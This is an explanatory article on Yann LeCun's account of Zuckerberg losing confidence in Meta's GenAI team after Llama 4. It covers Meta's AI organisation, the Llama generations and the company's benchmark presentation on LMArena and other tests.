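# Zuckerberg's loss of confidence in Meta's GenAI team after Llama 4, as described by Yann LeCun

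## Meta's AI groups and the people who built Llama

Llama is a family of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released four generations of it between February 2023 and April 2025. The fourth, Llama 4, went badly. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in an interview published on 2 January 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder and chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved and "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization" (quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

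GenAI was the product group that built Llama 4. LeCun worked at FAIR, a separate Meta research lab that he had founded but no longer ran. The two groups are easy to confuse because FAIR made the first Llama, some of the same people then worked on Llama 2 under GenAI's name, and both groups reported to the same executive from January 2024.

### Models, weights and benchmarks

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. With further training, it can answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. Training sets its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers give a model's size as its number of parameters, so a "70B" model has 70 billion.

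If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run, alter and build on the model. Meta published Llama's weights, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept those of their leading models private. Meta called Llama "open source", but *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the Open Source Initiative, which coined that term, objected in October 2024. "Open weights" is more exact, because Llama's licence carried restrictions that ordinary open-source software lacks and Meta did not release the training data.

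A benchmark is a standard test, usually a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, that lets people compare models. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from the humanities to the sciences. HumanEval asks the model to write short programs, then runs each one to see whether it works. The score depends partly on how the tester runs the test. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the first Llama, reports two scores for its largest model on the same set of middle-school mathematics problems. With the same weights, the model got 50.9% right when it gave one answer per problem, and 69.7% when it gave 100 answers per problem and the most common one counted.

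Developers can also tune a single model in several ways, for example to make it better at conversation. A variant is a version tuned differently from the model released under the same name.

### FAIR, the research lab

LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in December 2013 as founding director of FAIR, Fortune (2025) reports. FAIR first stood for Facebook AI Research and now stands for Fundamental AI Research. Zuckerberg personally picked LeCun, a longtime professor at New York University. LeCun told Goldman that his first question about the job was whether Facebook would open-source its work. He later persuaded the company to open a FAIR lab in Paris, which it did in 2015, according to Fortune (2025). He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

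He stopped directing FAIR in 2018 but stayed at Meta as chief AI scientist. Since then he has researched systems that learn from video, "world models" that predict how a scene will change, and planning. This work is quite different from building chatbots. By 2023 Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, headed FAIR.

For most of its first decade, the company used AI behind the scenes to recommend and moderate posts. FAIR's first widely noticed attempt at a public language model was Galactica, trained on scientific texts and released in November 2022. Galactica made up research papers and wrote fluently about the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta's researchers took the demo down after three days of criticism, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

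### GenAI, the product group

Zuckerberg announced the new group on 27 February 2023. He called it a "top-level product group" for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and it was meant to get the technology into Meta's apps faster. He chose Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had joined Meta in 2020 after 16 years at Apple, to lead it under Chris Cox, the chief product officer. Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023) noted that researchers doing longer-term and academic work would carry on outside the group.

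The new AI team started with dozens of employees from teams scattered around the company, according to Fortune (2023), and senior executives were closely involved almost immediately. That April, Fortune reported, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth said that he, Zuckerberg and Cox were spending "most" of their time on the team. Al-Dahle told Goldman that his job was to build state-of-the-art models and put them into products at record speed.

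In January 2024 Zuckerberg moved FAIR into the same part of the company as GenAI. LeCun, Pineau and Al-Dahle now all reported to Cox. The move brought the research lab closer to the products, which Pineau welcomed, but the two groups did not merge. Zuckerberg also gave FAIR the long-range goal of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with humanlike intelligence.

Alexandr Wang, who became important later, was not at Meta in these years. He ran Scale AI, a company he had founded that prepares and labels training data for AI developers.

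### Who built each Llama

LeCun explained who built the Llama models in a post on X in late November 2025. According to Blockchain.News' summary, *Yann LeCun Clarifies Role in Llama AI Models* (2025), about a dozen people at FAIR in Paris made the first Llama, and GenAI made Llama 2, 3 and 4. LeCun said he had not worked directly on any of them.

Other evidence mostly supports LeCun's account. Goldman also says that researchers at FAIR developed the first Llama, over the winter after Galactica. The paper has 14 authors, close to LeCun's "dozen", but it lists their affiliation only as "Meta AI", so the detail about Paris depends on his account. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023, three days before Zuckerberg announced GenAI, which is also consistent with what LeCun says.

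*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists "GenAI, Meta" as the affiliation on its title page and thanks Al-Dahle and another executive, Manohar Paluri, as GenAI's leadership. The organisation responsible had changed since the first Llama, but a good part of the expertise carried over. Hugo Touvron is first author of both papers, and five more of the original 14 authors also signed the second. The acknowledgements thank another four as members of the original team "who helped get this work started". This is consistent with Goldman's account that Zuckerberg assembled the new group from across the company, including FAIR.

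There is less evidence about who built the later models, but it is consistent. When Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, Joe Spisak, a director of product management for generative AI, was leading the Llama effort on the product side, according to Sequoia Capital's *Meta's Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*. Gergely Orosz, who writes the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, also credits GenAI with every Llama after the first. That may not be independent confirmation, since his wording is close to LeCun's and he gets some of the surrounding dates wrong.

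| Generation | First release | Built by | Sizes released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 24 February 2023 | FAIR | 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | GenAI | 7B, 13B, 70B |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | GenAI | 8B, 70B; 405B in July 2024 (Llama 3.1) |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | GenAI | Scout (109B), Maverick (400B) |

LeCun did claim one contribution, which was arguing for the open release of Llama 2. "I advocated for this internally," he told a conference in September 2023, long before Llama 4 existed (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Pineau also supported open release. Other executives worried about legal exposure and about how Meta would charge for something it had given away. Zuckerberg heard them all out and then, by LeCun's account, made the decision himself.

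### What people expected of Llama 4

The first Llama impressed people mainly because it performed so well for its size. Its 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks. Meta was wary after Galactica and made researchers apply for access, but the weights leaked within weeks. The demand from developers surprised LeCun and other Meta leaders, and it became a large part of the argument for releasing the next version openly.

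Touvron and colleagues, who built Llama 2, reported that it was the strongest open model of its day in their own tests but fell well short of GPT-4, the best closed model. On MMLU, the 70B version scored 68.9, close to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, at 70.0, but below GPT-4 at 86.4. The gap with GPT-4 was wider on HumanEval, where Llama 2 scored 29.9 and GPT-4 scored 67.0.

Llama 3 closed most of that gap. Goldman wrote in November 2024 that its largest version matched or beat the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks. By then people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman that over 90% of the open-source AI models in use derived from Llama. Zuckerberg was already predicting that people would look back on Llama 3.1 as the point when open-source AI started to become the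 industry standard. In 2026, Orosz called Llama 3 the most competitive language model Meta had made.

Meta had also come to depend on Llama, which ran its AI assistant in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, text tools for advertisers, and part of the software in its smart glasses. Meta expected to spend as much as $40 billion on capital investment in 2024 and significantly more in 2025, and some investors could not see where the revenue would come from if the models were free. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, called giving them away "a stroke of genius", in part because thousands of outside developers were improving Llama, which had helped Meta catch up so fast. That reasoning holds only while developers prefer Llama to the alternatives, so a weak generation of models would hurt the strategy as well as the products.

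By the autumn of 2024, Meta was training Llama 4 on a cluster of more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Zuckerberg said the cluster was bigger than any other he had seen reported. After Llama 3, and with that much hardware, it was natural to expect Llama 4 to at least match the best closed models.

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025 and announced a third, Behemoth. All three have a "mixture of experts" design, in which the network contains many sub-networks and uses only a fraction of them on any given piece of text. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, but each uses 17 billion at a time. Both take images as well as text. Behemoth was to have about 2 trillion parameters, with 288 billion active at a time. It was still in training when the other two came out, and Meta never released it.

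### Dates, April 2025 to January 2026

- **2 April 2025:** Pineau, the head of FAIR, is stepping down, according to Fortune's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach* (2025).
- **5 April 2025:** Meta releases Llama 4 Scout and Maverick and announces Behemoth.
- **May 2025:** Meta splits GenAI, and a new unit called AGI Foundations takes over the Llama models.
- **June 2025:** Meta agrees to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI, for a 49% stake, and hires Wang.
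- **30 June 2025:** Zuckerberg creates Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), a division that absorbs Meta's AI teams, with Wang in charge as chief AI officer.
- **August 2025:** Meta divides MSL into four groups, among them FAIR and TBD Lab, the small group that builds its most advanced new models.
- **October 2025:** Meta cuts about 600 jobs in MSL.
- **11 November 2025:** The Financial Times reports that LeCun has told colleagues he plans to leave and found a start-up.
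- **19 November 2025:** LeCun is leaving Meta after 12 years, reports SiliconANGLE's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann Lecun exits company* (2025).
- **27 November 2025:** Blockchain.News summarises LeCun's post on who built each Llama.
- **19 December 2025:** Fortune describes the plans of LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs.
- **2 January 2026:** The Financial Times publishes its interview with LeCun.

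## What LeCun said and how he was placed to know it

Melissa Heikkilä of the Financial Times interviewed LeCun over lunch in Paris in December 2025, after he had announced that he was leaving Meta but before he left. The newspaper published the interview on 2 January 2026, and Ars Technica republished it. Only a few sentences are about Llama 4. The Decoder quotes most of them, and they contain five claims:

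- The Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks, so the results "were fudged a little bit".
- Zuckerberg "was really upset" and "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this".
- As a result he "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization".
- "A lot of people have left" already.
- Many of those who were still there "will leave" too.

LeCun gave no names, numbers or dates for any of this.

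### What the wording leaves open

It is not clear what LeCun meant by "this". He had been talking about the benchmark results, so the natural reading is that Zuckerberg lost confidence in the people involved in those, who may have been few. But LeCun went straight on to the whole of GenAI, which makes more sense if "this" was Llama 4 in general, since far more of the organisation would have worked on the model than on its published scores. He may also have meant that Zuckerberg blamed a whole organisation for what a few people had done. The printed interview is not enough to tell which he meant, because journalists select and trim, and the sentences may have been further apart in conversation than in print.

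Zuckerberg's reasons for what he did differ between the two readings. If he was upset about the benchmarks, he had stopped trusting what his staff told him and the public. If he was upset about Llama 4 as a whole, he may have concluded that his staff were not good enough to build the next model. He could have had both reasons.

"Sidelined" is also vague. It could mean that Zuckerberg dismissed people, moved them to less important work, gave the next models to someone else, or stopped listening to their managers. LeCun said "basically" both times, which suggests he was summarizing rather than describing a formal decision.

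*Départ de Yann LeCun, frustrations de la nouvelle équipe*, from the French newsletter Parlons Futur, quotes an English-language press report that made a narrower claim than LeCun's, that Zuckerberg "sidelined some of the people who worked on that project", meaning Llama 4. The report places the model's release "earlier this year", so it dates from 2025, before LeCun's interview came out. LeCun also used the word "sidelined", but about an entire organisation rather than some of the people on one project. The shared word is weak corroboration, because LeCun could have read the report or talked to the same people as the reporter. The difference in scope is more useful, because it can be checked against the later reorganisations.

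LeCun's forecast is hard to test because he set no deadline and did not say how many departures would count as "a lot". He also did not say whether he meant departures from GenAI or from Meta as a whole, although he made the remark right after the one about GenAI. People leave any large technology company every month, so a few departures in 2026 would not show that he was right.

His most specific claim, about the use of different models, is also the one whose exact wording is least certain. The Decoder paraphrases it. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* puts "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results" in quotation marks, but may be quoting Heikkilä's sentence rather than LeCun's words.

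LeCun called the practice fudging, so he presumably meant that the team picked whichever variant did best on each test and presented the scores as if they belonged to one model. His claim could also describe publishing separate scores for Scout and Maverick, the two Llama 4 models Meta released, which would be legitimate. He did not say which variants or tests were involved.

### How the press retold it

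Other outlets retold the interview within days, and several made LeCun's remarks firmer or more specific. Slashdot wrote in its headline that LeCun confirmed "Llama 4 Benchmark Manipulation", and quoted "Results Were Fudged" without his "a little bit". In its summary, it wrote that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved "in the release", taking LeCun's ambiguous "this" to mean Llama 4 as a whole. The Decoder described Zuckerberg as "furious", while LeCun had said "really upset".

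Briefly's *Yann LeCun* includes a press report that Meta's researchers used different versions of Maverick and Scout on different benchmarks. This may well be what LeCun meant, but The Decoder and Slashdot don't quote him naming either model.

Two articles attribute Zuckerberg's frustration to more than the benchmarks. *Yann LeCun calls Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'* reports that Zuckerberg grew frustrated after disappointing progress on Llama, and that the benchmark episode then soured him on the existing AI team. Ngo (2026), in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*, also attributes the frustration to Llama's progress. This reading of the interview is sensible, since a company pleased with its model has little reason to fudge the results. But it joins two causes that LeCun did not separate in the sentences quoted.

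The retellings are least accurate about the departures. CNBC's *AI godfather says Meta’s new 29-year-old AI boss is ‘inexperienced’* (2026) reported that LeCun had "warned of a staff exodus from the company". According to the subheading of Small's *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* (2026), he warned that Wang would trigger the exodus. But in the words Small quotes, LeCun did not blame Wang for any departures. He mentioned the departures straight after Zuckerberg's treatment of GenAI, whose troubles began before Wang arrived.

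LeCun was describing Zuckerberg's loss of confidence in Meta's GenAI team. The article *'Lost confidence'* uses that phrase to introduce "the truth behind his exit", which could mislead someone who reads only the headline into thinking that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in LeCun.

### His account of what went wrong

LeCun also told Heikkilä that things had reached that point after Zuckerberg pressed GenAI to develop AI and put it into products faster, and communication broke down. He said his side had "a lot of new ideas and really cool stuff", but GenAI only wanted things that were "essentially safe and proved". "When you do this, you fall behind," he added. The Decoder interprets this as a split between Meta's researchers and product teams that began well before Llama 4 failed.

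LeCun's account makes Zuckerberg partly responsible for the failure that upset him. He demanded speed, so people chose methods they already knew would work, and the model suffered. LeCun did not say that the same pressure led anyone to fudge the benchmarks, though that is a plausible inference.

LeCun's account also gives only one side of an old argument, in which research labs often think product groups are timid and product groups often think the labs' ideas are not ready. He named none of the ideas that GenAI turned down, so nobody can check whether they would have helped. Llama 4 was the first Llama to use a mixture of experts, but Mistral and DeepSeek had already released strong models with that design, so adopting it fits LeCun's description of a team that preferred proven methods.

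Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later gave a different explanation. According to *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (2026), a summary of his July 2026 interview with Alex Kantrowitz for Big Technology, he acknowledged that Meta fell behind with Llama 4 after "pulling forward future bets for Llama 3". In other words, Meta used some ideas in Llama 3 that it had been saving for later. Kantrowitz reports that by the time of the interview, Meta was renting models from some of its competitors.

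LeCun and Bosworth both describe Llama 4 as short of new ideas. Bosworth attributes this to timing, as a consequence of having made Llama 3 so good, while LeCun says the ideas existed and GenAI chose not to use them. Neither man is neutral. Bosworth was still a senior Meta executive, and in 2023 he had told staff that GenAI was taking up most of his time, so a failure of judgment inside GenAI would reflect badly on him too.

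### What LeCun could have known

LeCun was senior enough to know what Zuckerberg thought of GenAI. He had been chief AI scientist for seven years when he left, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. For part of that time, he and Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of GenAI, both reported to Chris Cox, so LeCun was close to GenAI's management without being part of it.

LeCun also dealt directly with Zuckerberg. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2026, he described weekly debates among Meta's leaders about whether to release Llama 2 openly, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. When he decided to leave Meta, he took his case to Zuckerberg. Abdullahi's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* quotes him as saying, "I told him I can do this faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta." According to LeCun, Zuckerberg replied, "OK,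 we can work together."

LeCun could have heard that Zuckerberg was upset from Zuckerberg himself or from executives who were present when he said so, but LeCun did not tell Heikkilä how he knew. "Lost confidence" describes Zuckerberg's thinking, which LeCun may have inferred from what Zuckerberg did next, as outsiders also could. If so, LeCun's remark is not independent of the evidence from the 2025 reorganisations.

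He was less well placed to know about the benchmarks. Five weeks before the interview appeared, he wrote on X that he had never worked directly on any Llama model, according to two Blockchain.News summaries of the post. The Decoder's version is looser, saying he had had "almost nothing" to do with the language-model project since the first Llama came out. By either account, he was not on the team that tested Llama 4, and he did not claim to have seen its results before Meta published them.

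The accusation was also public long before LeCun repeated it. People outside Meta had complained about the Llama 4 scores within days of the release in April 2025, and by December anyone who followed the subject could have made the same claim. He may have learned more from colleagues or may have been repeating the common view. He was describing what another group had done, although Slashdot wrote that he had "acknowledged" the manipulation, and other outlets used similar words that made it sound like a confession. It was new for someone so senior at Meta to agree with the critics.

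As Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun would have noticed colleagues leaving without any special access. Some who remained may have told him they were looking for other jobs, which would make his forecast better than a guess, but he did not say that they had.

### His interests

LeCun had several reasons to be unhappy with Meta, and the best known is Wang. Fortune reported in November 2025 that LeCun no longer answered to Cox but to Wang, who was less than half his age and had run a data-labelling company. LeCun told Heikkilä that Wang was "young" and "inexperienced" and had no experience of "how you practice research". He said of the new arrangement, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do."

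LeCun was less hostile than those lines suggest. Benzinga, summarising the interview, notes that Wang was only briefly his boss and was not actively directing his work. LeCun also said of Wang that "he learns fast, he knows what he doesn't know". Asked about Meta's pay offers to researchers at rival companies, reportedly as high as $100 million, he said the future would show whether they were a good idea.

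Resentment of Wang would not explain LeCun's story about GenAI. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, and Meta hired Wang in June. If GenAI had misreported its results and Zuckerberg no longer trusted it, he had a good reason to bring in somebody from outside. LeCun would have done better to argue that little was wrong with the old team if he only wanted to discredit Wang.

LeCun's opinion of language models is more of a problem, because someone who thinks a company has chosen the wrong technology will tend to notice when it does badly. He told Heikkilä that language models are "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, and that Meta's new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled". He suspected that some people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, would have liked him to keep this to himself. Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence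 chief Wang* (2026) treats this disagreement over language models as central to his outburst.

Even so, Llama 4 is poor evidence for LeCun's theory that language models as a whole lead nowhere, because it disappointed people by being worse than other companies' language models. LeCun did not use it as evidence for that theory in the passage about GenAI. He complained there that the group had been too cautious and then made its results look better than they were, and someone who fully believed in language models could make the same complaint.

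LeCun also had a financial interest in how Llama 4's failure was explained. *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025), published on 19 December 2025, the month of the lunch, reported on his efforts to raise funds for AMI Labs, which was to build world models with LeCun as executive chairman. Investors might reasonably have asked why Meta's chief AI scientist had presided over a failure like Llama 4. It helped that he could answer that a separate organisation had built it and had ignored the new ideas it was offered. He made the first point in a post in late November and the second in the interview.

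He also had reasons to be careful about what he said. Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reports from an internal memo that he would stay until the end of the year, so he was still a Meta employee when he had lunch with Heikkilä. According to the same article, Meta planned to work with his start-up, but the details were not final. Smith also describes Meta as a partner in the venture, though not an investor. Telling a newspaper during those talks that Meta had fudged its results was risky, which is some reason to think he believed it, but it doesn't show how well he knew the details.

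These interests mostly affect LeCun's explanation of the failure. The claim that GenAI should have listened to the researchers flatters him, since GenAI turned down his ideas, and it needs support from people who were in GenAI at the time. His claims that Zuckerberg was upset and that people left are simpler, and he would have gained little by making them up.

### What he said later in 2026

LeCun was calmer in later interviews. On 22 January he told MIT Technology Review that people make their decisions rationally and that there was no reason to be upset. If he meant Zuckerberg as well as himself, this changes his account of why Zuckerberg acted, though not necessarily of what Zuckerberg did. He had told Heikkilä that Zuckerberg was upset with the people involved and so pushed a whole organisation aside.

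When AMI Labs launched, LeCun told WIRED, in remarks that Abdullahi quotes, that he had left Meta because it planned to do much the same as other language-model developers, "which is not my interest". AMI Labs and Meta were still discussing a partnership, and LeCun suggested that his company's models might one day run the assistant in Meta's smart glasses.

At VivaTech he went into more detail, focusing on FAIR. The world-model project had started inside the lab, where Joelle Pineau led it until she left in 2025. According to French Tech Journal, Zuckerberg and Bosworth both supported it. Then Zuckerberg created TBD Lab "to bridge FAIR and the Llama organization", and FAIR had to work on TBD Lab's short-term goals. There was also talk of limiting what researchers could publish. LeCun had wanted Facebook to share its work since before he took the job, and this was enough to make him leave.

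LeCun's explanations for leaving Meta are consistent. In December he said that staying had become "politically difficult", and by June he was explaining why. None of these explanations depends on what happened to GenAI, so he could be wrong about how Zuckerberg treated the Llama team and still be right about why he left.

The remark about TBD Lab fits poorly with LeCun's earlier claim. If Zuckerberg had sidelined the entire organisation behind Llama, it is odd that he would set up a new lab to connect it with FAIR. One possible explanation is that "the Llama organization" means AGI Foundations, which by then had taken over the Llama models from GenAI. Another is that TBD Lab began as a bridge and then took over the most important work, leaving the older group in place with less to do. The description of the lab as a bridge is French Tech Journal's summary and not a quotation, so it is weak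 evidence. Still, it suggests that "the entire GenAI organization" was a loose description of something more complicated.

LeCun insisted at VivaTech that he was not bitter and said he had "good relations with Mark and Buzz". "Buzz" is presumably Bosworth, whose nickname is Boz. LeCun does not seem to have taken back anything he told Heikkilä.

### Replies from Meta and from Wang

Meta did not immediately respond when Benzinga asked for comment in January, and it does not appear to have answered the claims about Llama 4 since. No one who worked on the model seems to have replied publicly to the interview either, whether to defend the results or to confirm what LeCun said about Zuckerberg. This silence is weak evidence for or against his account, because Meta was negotiating a partnership with him and had little to gain from arguing about a model it had already moved on from.

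The closest denial dates from the original controversy in April 2025, when a Meta AI executive, who has since left, wrote on X that claims that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets were "simply not true and we would never do that" (Fortune, 2026). Training on a test set means training a model on the questions later used to evaluate it. LeCun instead accused the team of using different models for different tests. A company could do that without training on the questions, so the executive and LeCun could both be telling the truth.

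Wang was asked about LeCun on the podcast Core Memory in May 2026. Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026) bills the episode as Wang's first time speaking about the events of the past year. It also says Zuckerberg hired Wang because he felt that Meta was fading in the AI race and had "decided that Wang was the rescue plan". This is the host's description, not Zuckerberg's, but it matches LeCun's account on the main point, that Zuckerberg did not expect the people he already had to catch up.

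Wang responded mildly. According to Business Insider's *Alexandr Wang wants AI's feuding leaders to take a chill pill* (2026), he said he had met LeCun in India a few weeks after the "inexperienced" remark, and that LeCun had congratulated Meta Superintelligence Labs on Muse Spark, the model it released in April 2026. "I think everyone always knows what Yann is thinking," he added (the article credits this line to LeCun, evidently by mistake). He hoped they would get on better in time. The article does not report him discussing Llama 4 or GenAI. He was still running Scale AI when Meta released Llama 4, so his account would have been second-hand.

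## The Llama 4 benchmark results: what was measured and what was altered

LeCun's remark about the benchmarks is easier to check than anything else he said about GenAI, because the scores, the released models and some of the votes behind the scores are public. In April 2025 critics accused Meta of trying out dozens of private versions on LMArena, a public leaderboard, before submitting a specially tuned model, and of training Llama 4 on test questions. Zuckerberg acknowledged the tuned model, and researchers outside Meta documented the private versions. The claim about test questions comes from an anonymous post, and Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of GenAI, denied it.

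### How LMArena turns votes into scores

A visitor to LMArena types a prompt and gets answers from two models chosen by the site and labelled only A and B. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting. Visitors ask whatever they like, so developers have no fixed list of questions to train on.

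Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Since December 2023 LMArena has therefore used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that people also use to rank players in sports and games. It gives each AI model a score, chosen so that the gaps between scores fit the recorded votes as well as possible. If one model's score is D points above another's, its expected win rate against the other is

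1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Two models with the same score should each win half the time. A lead of 20 points corresponds to a 53% win rate, 100 points to 64%, and 400 points to 91%, or ten wins for every loss. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 500 points to every score would not change these predictions. Meta and many others call the score "Elo", after the chess rating system that LMArena used at first.

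Each LMArena score estimates how often visitors prefer a model's answers. Because the estimate comes from a limited number of votes, LMArena publishes a margin of error with it and takes the margins into account when it ranks models. Visitors may prefer an answer because it is correct, or because it is long, friendly and neatly laid out. LMArena's optional "style control" setting is meant to remove the effect of length and formatting.

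### The experimental Maverick

Meta's launch announcement of 5 April 2025, *The Llama 4 herd*, credited Maverick with the best performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score ranked second. Meta disclosed that this version was experimental but not that it was unavailable to the public. The same list of highlights ended by inviting readers to download Scout and Maverick that day, and most of them would have assumed that they were getting the model with that score.

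Users soon noticed that Maverick behaved differently on LMArena than elsewhere, even when they used the standing instructions Meta recommended. Nathan Lambert pointed to the wording of the announcement in *Llama 4*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, and concluded that "it is just a different model". He called the results "fake" and Meta's failure to release the model "a major slight" to its community. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said in a post on 8 April that he had compared answers from the two versions and that "they aren't close", as quoted in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*.

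In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, LMArena responded that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a model customised to please human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. It also promised to tighten its policies and to test the version that developers could download.

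Meta had not clearly broken a rule. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had correctly given this one a name ending in "Experimental". Meta told The Verge that it tries out all sorts of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious what developers would do with the open model. It did not explain in that statement why it had advertised the score of a model that developers could not get.

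The published contests showed how the experimental model won votes. Its answers were consistently longer than its rivals' and had more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). With style control switched on, the model fell from second place to fifth. That is still a high rank, so either the content of its answers was good too or the setting missed part of what visitors liked, such as a friendly tone.

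By 12 April LMArena had tested the released Maverick, which came 32nd. Later that month an interviewer put it at 35th.

The fall of thirty places shows that the advertised score was a very poor guide to the model Meta released, since both ranks came from the same site and the same sort of voters, only days apart. It doesn't prove that the released model was bad. The Decoder pointed out that the differences in score between models were often tiny, and that Qwen 2.5, an older Chinese model, ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude Sonnet 3.7.

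In late April, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had been "relatively easy for our team" to tune a version of Maverick "that could be way at the top", and that the released version had "no tuning for that at all" (*Mark Zuckerberg*). He offered this as a reason to be careful with benchmarks, many of which he called "quite easily gameable". He did not mention that Meta had used the tuned version's score when it launched the model.

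He also told Patel that optimising too much for such tests had "led us astray", and that Meta now judged its models mainly by how people used its AI assistant. But he said he was "pretty happy" with the first Llama 4 releases. If he was already as upset as LeCun later said, he was hiding it, as a chief executive promoting a new product probably would. Still, he described the tuning as something his team could do easily and gave no hint that anyone had hidden it from him, which is some evidence against the idea that the LMArena episode alone made him lose confidence in the team.

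### How the released models did in other tests

Besides the LMArena score, Meta published results on about ten standard benchmarks. Meta's developer page, *Llama 4*, lists scores for Maverick of 80.5% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU; 69.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions; and 43.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Meta wrote in its notes that it did not use majority voting, which takes the most common of many answers as the model's answer. It had used that method in one test of the first Llama.

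The research group Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond itself and got 67%, with a standard error of 2.8 points. Meta's figure is one standard error higher. If the true score were 67%, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time, so the gap is no sign of inflation. But Meta could have overstated the result by up to about five points without the difference being statistically significant. Epoch AI checked one model from each of eight developers this way and found no significant discrepancy for any.

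Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines several tests into one index, first gave Maverick 49 points and Scout 36. DeepSeek's V3, the Chinese open-weight model Meta had compared Maverick to, scored 53. Artificial Analysis then changed its grading to accept multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A", and Scout rose to 43 and Maverick to 50, The Decoder reported. Scout gained seven points with no change to the model, so a low early score was not good evidence that Meta had exaggerated.

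The results were more damaging on tests that Meta had not reported. Vals AI's *Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout evaluated on all benchmarks!* (2025) found a large gap between performance on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can look up, and on private ones. Maverick came fifth of 27 models on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU Pro, but 28th of 34 on a tax test and 37th of 54 on a contract law test. It came last of 32 on MedQA, a set of medical questions. It averaged 67.0% over all the tests, against 74.7% for DeepSeek V3.

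Llama 4 also did poorly on long documents. Meta advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, although it had trained the model on texts of only up to 256,000. As evidence, Meta cited tests of whether the model could find an item in a long text. Lambert objected that passing such a test is necessary for a good long-context model but not sufficient. Fiction.live instead tests models with questions about long stories, which require keeping track of time and of which character knows what. According to The Decoder, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of the questions correctly at 120,000 tokens, compared with 28.1% for Maverick and 15.6% for Scout.

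Maverick was still a clear improvement on Llama 3.1, which was released in July 2024. In Epoch AI's tests, it scored 67% on GPQA Diamond and 73% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 51% and 50% for Llama 3.1. But it scored only 16% on Aider Polyglot, a programming test on which an OpenAI model released nine days later scored 32%. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the group was tracking at the time. That is respectable for a mid-sized model, but far below second place and well short of what people expected after Llama 3.

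### The 27 private variants

LMArena lets developers test models under code names before release. In late April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues published evidence in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had done this on an unusual scale. The group was led from Cohere, an AI developer with its own models on the leaderboard, and included academics from Princeton, Stanford and other universities. They analysed about 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers. They acknowledge that some of them had submitted models to LMArena, and that they began the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests.

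LMArena removes private models from the data it publishes, so the researchers used a script to find them. Between January and March 2025 it entered about 150 contests a day, 5,864 in all, and asked the models "Who are you?" LMArena discards votes from contests in which a model reveals its identity, so the script did not distort the rankings. As a further precaution, it then asked a very easy question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie.

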